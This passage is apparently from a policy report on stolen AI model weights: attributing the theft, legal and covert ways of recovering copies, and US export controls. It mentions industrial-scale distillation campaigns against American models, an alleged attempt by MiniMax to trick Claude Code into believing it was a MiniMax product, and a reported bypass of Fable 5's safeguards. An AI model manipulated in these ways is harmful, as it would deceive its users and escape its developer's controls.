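Even a perfect match shows only whose model was copied. The company running the copy may have bought the weights from a broker and not know who took them. Investigators would still need to trace the copy back to the theft.

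### The September 2026 advisory

The best recent example of American agencies publicly accusing foreign companies involves distillation, not copied weights. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory about the distillation of American models, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

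The White House had made a vaguer accusation on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memo that the government "has information indicating" that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running industrial-scale campaigns. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called this "pure slander". According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the State Department reportedly told its diplomats the day after the memo to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax by name.

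American companies had identified suspects much earlier. Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface in 2024, according to an earlier Just Security article. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The agencies named companies almost two years after the first signs.

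Most of the public evidence came from the companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that the company identified the attackers using internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched other accounts to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

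Anthropic could see all this because the companies had to keep using its service, but a thief with the weights would not need to. The evidence of a theft would come from one break-in, perhaps months old, and from whatever the thief did with the copy on his own machines.

The agencies worded each level of attribution differently. They described the machines and accounts as a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that hid where requests came from. They named the six companies without hedging. On the sponsor, they wrote only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". If they used "likely" as the 2015 directive defines it, they thought the probability was 55 to 80 per cent. Being aware of the campaigns is also much less than directing them. Agencies can be just as cautious about hacking. In August, NSA (2026) joined a warning about a hacking group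 called QTFY, and the advisory's title described the group as "China-linked".

The advisory gives much more detail about what each company took than about how the agencies know. For example, the agencies wrote that MiniMax had tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing it was a MiniMax product. Some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek updated both of its models later, so the agencies may have meant the updates, but then their dates are wrong. They also wrote that Moonshot had distilled GPT-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone may download.

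These slips make the advisory less convincing to sceptical readers, who can't check the evidence behind it, but they don't undermine the main accusation, which several American companies had made independently. The agencies' claim that distillation is the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' work is also hard to assess. They inferred it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a company can collect a great deal of data without depending on it. Just Security had written in the spring that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular company.

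On 9 September, China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless, described distillation as common practice around the world, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the accusation to suppress Chinese companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The state newspaper Global Times complained in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had provided no evidence.

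After a theft of weights, the ministry could not use its argument that everybody distils, because no company openly claims a right to copy a rival's secret files. Beijing would have to deny that the theft happened or that it had any part in it. A fingerprint match on published weights would make it hard to deny the theft, but would do little to show that Beijing was involved.

A day later, Anthropic said it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Xiaomi's laboratory was one of the seven but isn't on the agencies' list of six. The government either lacked the evidence against Xiaomi or thought it too weak to publish.

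### Sony Pictures and SolarWinds

In older hacking cases, the government went public much faster. Employees of Sony Pictures found their computers disabled on 24 November 2014, and the FBI blamed the North Korean government 25 days later. It cited similarities to earlier North Korean malware and internet addresses associated with the country. Some private researchers were unconvinced, since another hacker could have copied the tools. In January, the FBI's director, James Comey, added that the hackers had sometimes forgotten to hide their real addresses. *The New York Times* then reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks since 2010, which would explain why officials had been so sure.

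The Justice Department did not announce criminal charges against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, until September 2018, almost four years after the attack. It has never had him in custody.

SolarWinds disclosed the breach of its software on 13 December 2020. About three weeks later, on 5 January 2021, the FBI, CISA, ODNI and NSA jointly described the intruders as "likely Russian in origin". On 15 April, four months after the disclosure, the White House formally named Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, and the intelligence agencies had high confidence in that attribution. The hackers had first entered SolarWinds' network in 2019, more than a year before the company disclosed the breach.

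A theft of weights could take longer to attribute. The Sony hackers wiped computers and published stolen emails, and the SolarWinds hackers broke into many organisations, so investigators had plenty of evidence to compare. A spy who copied one file from one developer and then did nothing visible would leave much less.

### Whether the response has to wait

If an insider stole the weights, the developer's access records may identify the thief in days, because only a limited number of employees can reach the weights. The FBI can search the thief's home as soon as it has probable cause. Whether a foreign government recruited the thief affects the charge and the sentence, but agents can investigate that after they have the drive holding the weights.

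In the state intrusion case, the developer can shut out the intruder and CISA can warn other companies without knowing who the intruder is. CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect the affected software on the day SolarWinds disclosed its breach, more than three weeks before any agency publicly mentioned Russia.

The measures the government can take against the thief depend on how much it knows. A general restriction on a country requires knowing only which country was responsible, while sanctions on a company require evidence about that company. To delete the stolen copy, the government must find the server that holds it. Finding that server matters more for the operation than identifying the sponsor. Officials who wait for high confidence about the sponsor before preparing the operation could lose their chance, because the thief can make more copies in the meantime. But attacking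 the wrong server or publicly accusing the wrong government could do serious damage. The sensible course is to start with measures that don't depend on the thief's identity and prepare the others while the analysts work.

The response to a public leak would depend least on identifying the thief. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began posting the NSA's own hacking tools online, and the US government has never publicly identified its members. Microsoft nevertheless fixed the most dangerous flaws in March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, a month before the group published the tools that exploited them. If criminals posted a frontier model's weights, hospitals and banks would need to strengthen their defences straight away, whoever the criminals were. Investigators would still need to identify the thieves to arrest them and to find out whether a foreign service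 had copied the weights first and used the leak as cover.

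## Whether a stolen model could be recovered

Recovery means seizing or deleting every stolen copy of the weights. The FBI might manage this in the first hours of the insider case. Once a foreign intelligence service has the weights in its own country, or criminals have posted them, recovery is close to impossible.

### What counts as recovery

The definition is strict because one remaining copy is as useful to the thief as a hundred. Agents have not recovered the model if they arrest the thief but an accomplice still has the weights, or if they seize a drive whose contents the thief has already uploaded elsewhere.

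A developer that wins damages gets money, usually after a long wait. In 2020 a jury awarded the radio maker Motorola Solutions about $764.6 million against its Chinese rival Hytera for stealing trade secrets and infringing copyright, and a court later reduced the sum to $543.7 million, according to Mondaq's *The DTSA Turns Ten* (2026). By then Hytera had been selling radios based on the stolen code for years. Federal trade-secret cases that reached trial between 2023 and 2025 took a median of 1,124 days, just over three years, so a frontier model would probably be out of date before the verdict.

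### Why recovery looks impossible

The government could never be sure that it had recovered a stolen model, because a thief can easily copy the weights and hide the copies anywhere, and nobody can prove that the last copy is gone. How far this argument holds depends on who the thief is.

Copying a model's weights is easy but takes time, so an employee who has just left the building may have only one copy. A portable drive that writes a gigabyte a second would need almost 18 minutes to copy a model the size of Mistral Large 4 (1.05 terabytes). Uploading the same file over a home connection at 40 megabits a second would take nearly two and a half days. A foreign intelligence service with a data-centre connection could make a dozen copies in under three hours. After a public leak, each download would create another copy.

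A stored copy is easy to hide, since it fits on a drive smaller than a pack of cards and looks like random data if the thief encrypts it. A copy in use is harder to hide, because the model has to fit into the memory of the chips that run it. At one byte per parameter, that would take eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which cost far more than most employees could afford. An employee would probably have to rent them, which leaves records. A state has its own chips, and if it ran the model for many users, it would need a copy on each group of chips. It could easily have dozens of working copies, even without backups.

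The hardest part is proving that a copy is gone. In 2010 the computer scientists Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik described how a small device can prove that it has erased its memory. Someone checking the device sends it enough random data to fill the memory, then asks for a calculation that uses all of that data. The device can't do the calculation if it has kept anything else. The method only works if the checker knows how much memory the device has, and it can't rule out a copy on another device.

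In the insider case, though, investigators can manage without such proof. Computers record which drives people plug into them, and cloud companies log uploads and downloads. If the developer's logs show that the weights were copied once, to one drive, and the employee's laptop and accounts show no further copying, agents can be fairly confident that they have the only stolen copy. They could still be wrong, for instance if the employee used a computer they don't know about. They could not do this with a foreign intelligence service, because it would not let them examine its computers.

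### The promise to delete at PowerSchool

In the public leak case, before posting the weights, the criminals might offer to delete them for a ransom. PowerSchool, an American school software company, accepted an offer like this.

In late 2024 Matthew Lane, a student in Massachusetts, used stolen login details to enter PowerSchool's network and moved its data to a server he had leased in Ukraine. PowerSchool and others then received threats to leak the records of more than 60 million students unless the company paid about $2.85 million in Bitcoin, according to the Justice Department's *Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions* (2025). PowerSchool paid, received a video that purported to show someone deleting the data, and declared the incident "contained". In January 2025 it told reporters it believed the data had been deleted without further copying,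 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PowerSchool Admits Ransom Payment Amid Fresh Extortion Demands*.

Four months later someone tried to extort four school boards with the same data. PowerSchool compared samples with the records from December and they matched, as Smalley (2025) reported in *Despite ransom payment, PowerSchool hacker now extorting individual school districts*. The company admitted there had always been a risk that the criminals would not delete the data, "despite assurances and evidence that were provided to us".

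Lane's arrest and four-year sentence did not lead to the recovery of the data either. He returned about $160,000, and most of the roughly $3 million ransom is still missing, according to SecurityWeek. In an earlier scheme to extort a telecommunications company, he had told the company, "We are the only ones with a copy of this data now." He had partners in that scheme, so he may not have known whether this was true.

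Other victims have had the same experience as PowerSchool. When British-led police took over servers of the LockBit ransomware gang in February 2024, they found that the gang still had data from victims who had paid. Gangs that extort many companies have some reason to keep their promises, since victims stop paying a gang that is known to cheat. That reason would be weak for criminals who had stolen a frontier model, because a single sale to a foreign government could earn them more than their reputation is worth. A developer might still pay to delay publication, but it could not safely treat the weights as recovered.

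### Warrants and the first hours of an insider theft

American investigators and developers have several ways to reach a copy inside the United States. The table shows how long each took in a real case. None of these cases involved model weights.

| Tool | Who asks for it | What it can reach | Time taken in one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search warrant | FBI | Homes, devices and accounts in the United States | The FBI searched Linwei Ding's home eight days after Google learned of his investor pitch |
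| Civil order to a cloud company | Developer | Accounts on the company's servers | A judge ordered Google and Rackspace to preserve data within a week of the lawsuit |
| Civil seizure without notice | Developer | Devices in the accused person's own hands | A judge ordered a seizure about a week after the lawsuit |
| Remote deletion | FBI | Hacked computers in the United States | The FBI deleted hackers' files from email servers six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the attacks |

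Suppose a developer's security team sees an engineer copy the weights to a portable drive. The team suspends his accounts, saves the logs and calls the FBI. Agents who have probable cause can arrest him in a public place without a warrant and take a drive he is carrying. They generally need a warrant to search his home or read his devices, but a judge can issue one by telephone or email at any hour. If they have good reason to fear that he will destroy or move the drive, they can keep him out of his home while they wait for the warrant. If he tries to fly abroad, customs officers can search his luggage without a warrant.

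Speed matters less once the agents have the devices. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs federal search warrants, gives them at most 14 days to carry out the search, but they can take or copy whole drives in that time and examine them later. Encryption could prevent that examination. Seizing an encrypted drive would still take that copy from the engineer, but the agents couldn't confirm that it contained the weights or see what else he had done with them.

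The FBI has moved more slowly than this. An engineer could have uploaded a terabyte from home three times in the eight days of Ding's case, or in the nine days between OpenAI's discovery of the recorder and Abdulrahman Alfozan's arrest. The comparison is a little unfair, since agents had no known reason to think either man was copying a model at the time. But the developer would also have to notice the copying almost as it happened, which Google failed to do.

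### Copies held by cloud companies

If the engineer has uploaded the weights to an American cloud company, the FBI can require the company, without a judge's approval, to preserve the contents of his account for 90 days. The FBI then needs a warrant to obtain them. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, the warrant also covers data the company stores abroad. Neither step cuts off the engineer's access to the file, but the company can suspend his account under its terms of service, probably within minutes of a call from the FBI. Its logs should show whether anyone downloaded the file.

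A developer can also ask a civil court for an order to the cloud company. In *OOO Brunswick Rail Mgmt. v. Sultanov*, a 2017 case in California, a company accused two people of taking its confidential information. The judge ordered Google and Rackspace to preserve the data in the pair's accounts, because neither company had a duty to keep it without a court order. He refused to make them deliver physical copies to the court, reasoning that it was enough for them to preserve the data themselves. An order covering a stolen model would also have to stop the account holder from opening the file, and eventually require the company to delete it and its backups.

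### Seizure under the Defend Trade Secrets Act

The *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* allows the owner of a trade secret to ask a judge for a seizure without warning the person who has the secret. The judge must find, from specific facts, that this person probably stole the secret, has actual possession of it, would hide or destroy the material if warned, and would disobey an ordinary court order. The owner must not have publicised the request and must put up money in case the seizure turns out to be wrongful.

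Federal marshals normally carry out the seizure. The developer's own staff may not take part, although the judge can let an independent technical expert help. The court keeps whatever the marshals take, and nobody may copy it or connect it to a network before a hearing. The hearing normally has to happen within seven days, and the developer must prove there that the seizure was justified.

Timothy Lau's guide for judges, *Trade Secret Seizure Best Practices* (2017), recommends that applicants for a seizure order check the marshals' availability and nominate technical experts before filing. It also advises keeping seized devices in Faraday enclosures, which block radio signals, so that nobody can reach them over a wireless network. The seizure power does not extend to cloud companies, because data on their servers is not in the thief's actual possession.

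Judges have granted few of these orders. *The DTSA's Ex Parte Seizure Order*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, counted two granted and five refused in the Act's early period, though other cases were under seal. Ten years after the Act, *DTSA Data Shows Hidden Value Of Ex Parte Seizure Filings* (Pulido, Mitchell and Rieder, 2026) still described the remedy as "sparingly sought and rarely granted".

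Mission Capital, a New York finance firm, obtained an early seizure order under the Defend Trade Secrets Act after accusing a former employee named Romaka of downloading its contact lists. He said he had deleted them, but a forensic examination found that he had renamed and disguised the file, according to the law firm Finnegan (2020). Orrick's *Courts Still Heavily Favor Rule 65 TROs Over DTSA Ex Parte Seizures* (2017) recounts that the judge first issued an ordinary restraining order and approved a seizure only after Romaka had evaded delivery of the court papers five times. The marshal was to copy the lists and then delete them from Romaka's computer, according to Five Minute Law's *Ex Parte Seizure Orders Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017).

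Judges prefer ordinary restraining orders because these often suffice. Holland & Knight (2018) cites *Magnesita v. Mishra*, in which a restraining order was enough to take a man's personal laptop. AI companies already use such orders against insiders. Juries.AI sued a former co-founder in November 2025 and asked for an order that he return all its information. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted the request in part in *Juries.AI, Inc. v. Vincent Sheu* (2025).

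A developer could reasonably argue that the theft of weights justifies the stronger remedy, since a warned thief needs only minutes to make another copy. But the judge could do little about copies the thief had already made. In *Shumway v. Wright*, a dispute over computers and customer lists, the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah (2019) wrote that "backups and cloud storage make an effective 'seizure' difficult to achieve". A developer that suspects a crime would usually do better to call the FBI, whose agents can search for copies in more places and don't have to show that the thief would disobey a court order.

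### Deleting files by remote command

The FBI can sometimes delete files from a computer remotely. Judges normally issue warrants only for property in their own districts, but a 2016 amendment to Rule 41 lets them authorize agents to search computers remotely outside those districts and seize or copy data. They can do so if somebody has used technology to conceal the computer's location, or if agents are investigating hackers who have damaged computers in five or more federal districts.

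The government used this power in April 2021 after the attacks on Microsoft Exchange, a program that runs organisations' email. The hackers had left web shells, small pieces of code for controlling a server remotely. Owners removed thousands of these, but hundreds remained on American computers. With a judge's approval, the FBI sent a command through each of one group's remaining web shells to make the server delete only that shell, according to the Justice Department (2021). Agents didn't repair the underlying flaws or look for other malware. They acted without the owners' permission and tried to notify them afterwards. NetSec.News' *FBI Removes Malicious Web Shells from Hundreds of Corporate Exchange Servers* (2021) reported that this was thought to be the first such operation since the rule changed.

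The PlugX operation, announced in January 2025, was larger and much slower. According to the Justice Department, the Chinese government paid a group known as Mustang Panda to develop this version of the PlugX malware. The French security company Sekoia found the server that controlled it in September 2023, and French police had taken over the system by July 2024, according to Courthouse News. PlugX has a built-in command to delete itself. The FBI tested that the command affected nothing else on a computer, and obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024. By the time the last warrant expired, on 3 January 2025, the FBI had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the Justice Department. Sekoia's method also supported clean-ups in ten countries, which targeted 5,539 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted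 in Global Law Enforcement Operation* (2025).

In both operations the FBI removed malware from victims' computers. Deleting stolen weights from a thief's computer would be much harder. The hackers' code had given agents a way in, they knew exactly which file to remove, and the owners had no reason to resist. Weights are only data, so agents could not send them a command to delete themselves, and a thief would be trying to keep investigators out. The legal basis would also be weaker. Investigators used the part of Rule 41 that covers computers damaged by hackers, which does not describe a thief's own machine. The other part of the amendment might apply if the thief had hidden the machine's location. Once agents knew it was in the United States, they could physically seize it.

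An operation in early 2024 came closer to recovering stolen data. Russian military hackers had taken over home and office routers, and the FBI used malware already on the victims' devices to copy and delete "stolen and malicious data and files", according to the Justice Department. If a foreign service stored a developer's weights on a hacked American server on their way abroad, the FBI might be able to delete that copy in the same way, but the service would probably have another copy by then.

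### The exploits that Peter Williams sold

Peter Williams's case is the nearest precedent for an insider sending a dangerous digital capability abroad. Williams was the general manager of Trenchant, a division of the defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Over three years he stole eight components of exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. He sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. His contracts also promised periodic payments for technical support.

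A judge sentenced Williams in February 2026 to 87 months in prison. He had to forfeit $1.3 million, cryptocurrency, a house and luxury goods, and the government took action against the broker on the same day. There is no public sign that anyone recovered the components. The broker advertises itself as a reseller whose customers include the Russian government, so each component may have gone to several buyers. According to press accounts of the court papers, Williams recognised that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold.

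Williams's employer put its loss at $35 million, which is small compared with the cost of a frontier model. In his case, the government had a remedy that it would lack after a theft of weights. An exploit depends on a flaw in somebody else's software. If the agencies tell the software's maker, the maker can fix the flaw, and the exploit stops working on every updated device, even for unidentified buyers. Developers can't disable stolen weights remotely, so every copy that investigators miss keeps working.

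### Asking foreign governments for help

American courts can order a foreign company to stop using a stolen model if some part of the theft took place in the United States. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the Defend Trade Secrets Act to Hytera's foreign sales on this basis in 2024. The Fourth Circuit has since upheld an injunction against DMARC Advisor BV, a foreign firm that had misused trade secrets stored on American servers, according to Debevoise's *Trade Secrets Spotlight Newsletter* (2026). Such orders have force against a company with customers or assets in the United States, but a foreign intelligence service could ignore them, and US marshals have no authority to seize servers abroad.

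To recover weights held in another country, the Justice Department would have to ask that country's government for help. The United States has treaties with many countries under which each side collects evidence for the other, and a mutual legal assistance agreement with China has been in force since 2001. Such agreements typically let a government refuse a request that would harm its sovereignty or security, so China would almost certainly refuse if its own intelligence service had the weights. Requests between friendly governments can also be slow. A panel appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer other countries' requests.

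Allies can move faster when their police already know each other. Members of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime must keep a contact on duty around the clock and can ask one another to preserve data quickly. The members include most of Europe but not China or Russia. French police led the operation against PlugX, and police in several countries worked together to seize LockBit's servers. Hackers often move stolen files through rented servers in a third country. If the weights passed through a server in the Netherlands, Dutch police could seize the server, but at 10 gigabits a second the weights might be there for only 15 minutes.

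Acting without a foreign government's permission can have legal consequences even in ordinary criminal cases. In 2000 FBI agents lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with a fake job interview, recorded their passwords, and used them to copy files from the hackers' computers in Russia. An American court accepted the evidence. Russia's security service responded in 2002 by opening a criminal case against one of the agents for hacking.

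### Operations against foreign servers

The CIA or Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, could try to delete a stolen model from a server in China without asking anyone there. The president would have to approve a covert CIA operation in a written finding, and the government would have to inform Congress. Either organisation would also need access to the server, which can take months to get unless its hackers are already inside.

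The US government has deleted an adversary's files before. In November 2016 Cyber Command broke into accounts that the Islamic State used to run its online propaganda, deleted material and locked the administrators out. *The Washington Post* reported the next year that officials had argued over whether to warn the allied countries that hosted some of the servers, and that the group had been able to restore or move some of the content. LockBit was also back online within a week of the police operation, using backup servers that the police had missed.

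Backups are the most serious objection to trying to delete a stolen model. If a foreign service had five copies and American hackers had a 90 per cent chance of finding and deleting each one, independently of the others, they would have a 59 per cent chance of deleting them all. With ten copies, the chance would fall to 35 per cent. The chances are not really independent, since an informant might know where every copy is, or the service might keep one on a drive in a safe that no hacker could reach. The second is more likely, because intelligence services know that others try to hack them. The attempt would also alert the service, and American agencies could lose the access that let them see how it was using the model.

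The other main objection is that China might treat the deletion of files from a government computer as an attack and respond in kind. American agencies warned in February 2024 that Chinese hackers had already entered the networks of American energy, water and transport companies, apparently to be ready to disrupt them in a crisis. Supporters of an operation can reply that deleting a stolen file harms nobody physically, and that governments have mostly answered such intrusions with accusations, sanctions or intrusions of their own. This reply is weaker if the server also runs military systems, because China might think those systems were the target.

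The United States would risk retaliation even if the operation failed, and deleting four copies out of five would gain it little. An operation makes most sense very early, when the weights have reached only one known server. American hackers would already need access to that server, and the president would need to have approved the operation before the theft or within minutes of it.

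## What export controls and sanctions could do after the theft

If the US government cannot get the weights back, it can still punish people who move, buy or use them. The Commerce Department controls exports, and the Treasury and State departments can freeze foreigners' property and bar Americans from dealing with them. These powers put pressure on people and companies that need something from the United States, but they would not stop a foreign intelligence service from running a model on its own chips. They also have a large gap for stolen weights, because in November 2026 Commerce removed the one export rule written for model weights.

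### What counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations govern most civilian exports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the purpose.

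Under US export regulations, sending a file abroad is an export, just as shipping a machine is. An engineer in San Francisco who copies a model's weights to a server in Shenzhen has exported them to China. If the server's owner then sends them to Moscow, that is a re-export, and if he gives them to another company in Shenzhen, that is an in-country transfer. The United States claims authority over all three steps because an item of American origin stays subject to the regulations wherever it goes.

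Under US export regulations, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. An engineer who hands a drive containing the weights to a Chinese citizen on a work visa in Palo Alto has therefore exported them to China. Officials can exempt particular items from this rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, that the Biden administration had exempted most emerging technologies to avoid burdening American companies that employ foreigners.

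*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the weights the "cleanest fit" for export control because they are the technology itself. A hosted model's answer to a customer abroad fits much less well, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. BIS wrote in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, and that potential access to it is not enough. The weights of a hosted model stay on the developer's machines, and the user never sees them or the model's design or code. An answer might itself be technology, for instance if it explained how to make a controlled machine part, but then the export would be that answer and not the model.

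Lawyers could still dispute whether weights count as technology. The definition requires some item that the information is necessary for, and it is not obvious what that item is when the weights are the product. The deemed export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't read, and a defence lawyer could compare weights to it. BIS avoided both arguments in 2025 by naming weights explicitly.

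### The control on weights, from January 2025 to November 2026

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security added category 4E091 to its export control list. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, the category covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and exporters needed a licence to send these weights to any country.

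The rule also applied to weights that a foreign company had trained on advanced chips made with American technology. Companies based in certain allied countries could receive controlled weights without a licence if they kept them in a facility that met specified security standards. The government's online copy of the regulations, eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* (2026), still contained this exception in August 2026.

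Exporters had to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. The category still legally existed during the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models, though Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both treat it as gone by then. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026) that the rule remained in effect because Commerce had only started the process of repeal. GAO also found that the promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

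On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security repealed the controls on model weights through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a regulation mainly about foreign data centres that rent out advanced chips. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the regulation deleted 4E091 and the companion rule on weights trained abroad. The law firm's summary lists no new control on weights in their place.

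Anyone who sent such weights abroad without a licence between May 2025 and the repeal therefore broke a rule that was in force. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Hark* (1944) that revoking a regulation does not prevent prosecution for earlier violations, and the government has five years to bring an export case, as Pillsbury (2026) pointed out to companies that had relied on Commerce's announcement. A company that shipped weights openly in that period could fairly argue that it had relied on the announcement, but a thief who hid what he was doing could hardly make the same argument.

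### What controls closed weights now

An item that isn't on the control list is still subject to the regulations, in a residual class for ordinary goods. Most exports in that class need no licence, but one is required for embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea, for recipients on the Entity List (a published list of foreign organisations that BIS restricts), and for certain uses, including military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries.

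The result depends on who receives the weights. Suppose an engineer sends them to China in December 2026:

- If he knows they are for the Chinese military's intelligence arm, he needs a licence, and he commits an offence by sending them without one.
- If they go to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, the military-intelligence rule probably doesn't apply, because it defines such users as the intelligence organisations of the armed services.
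- If they go to Z.AI, a Chinese developer that BIS put on the Entity List in January 2025, he needs a licence.
- If they go to a start-up that isn't on the list, he probably needs no licence at all.

In the last case, the thief would still be guilty of stealing a trade secret, but export law would treat the weights of the most capable American model much like ordinary commercial goods, which usually need no export license.

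BIS could close the gap quickly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests publishing a control based on a model's technical features under category 0Y521, a holding class for items that BIS has not yet classified. Such a control would apply to every later movement of a stolen copy, even if the copy left the country before BIS imposed the control. BIS could also act by private letter, as it did in June 2026.

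### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, 9 June, having built it on Mythos 5, a more capable model for cybersecurity work. Within days, somebody told the administration that researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Press reports identified that person as Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

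On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS uses these letters to tell a single company privately that a named export now needs a licence. They take effect immediately, without public rulemaking. BIS has used them mostly to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone by midnight.

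Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed listed "trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 27 June 2026). According to DW, he withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. Access to Fable 5 resumed from 1 July.

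The episode shows that the government can use export law to shut down a model worldwide in a few hours. One reason for the speed is that BIS needed nobody else's approval. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that is-informed letters do not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

The other reason is that Anthropic held the model and obeyed, so officials did not have to find any servers. The company has its headquarters, staff and customers in the United States, and the letter threatened penalties.

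After a theft, a similar letter could do harm, because the developer's customers would lose access to the model while the thief kept it. If the letter also covered foreign employees, it would shut out engineers who might be needed to trace the intrusion. Up to 70 per cent of the technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), although the rule would not affect those who have become citizens or permanent residents. Any letter to a developer after a theft should therefore cover the weights and exempt the people investigating.

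### Whether the letter was lawful

Lutnick cited Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 Act, which authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited Section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries.

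The government's case is at least plausible. Congress wrote the 2018 Act broadly, is-informed letters are an established tool, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the claim about foreign military intelligence some basis in fact. The Harvard essay expects Commerce to argue that access amounts to release because a determined user can extract a model's abilities by distillation. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that an answer containing information needed to build or use a controlled hacking tool is itself technology. The 2018 Act also exempts most export decisions from the ordinary law under which companies sue agencies, so a challenger has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

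The objections are stronger for access to a model than for its weights. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau lacked it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS itself had urged Congress to pass the bill. The Harvard essay's objection on distillation is a comparison with object code. A skilled person can, with difficulty, recover source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat giving someone object code as a deemed export.

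The letter's breadth was another weakness. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in named countries, but Lutnick applied it to all foreigners, including Canadians. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called this scope unprecedented. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked whether Commerce had skipped the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies, and whether other models had the same abilities. Anthropic maintained that they did, and that the flaws in question were minor.

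On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer of Fable 5 with employees in Canada, sued in the federal court in Washington to overturn the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. The controls ended a week later, so the government can argue that there is nothing left for a court to decide.

After a theft, Commerce would not need the disputed theory about hosted access, because it could control the weights, which plainly move from one place to another when someone steals them. The objections about procedure and about applying a country-specific rule worldwide would remain.

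### Whether export law can bind a thief

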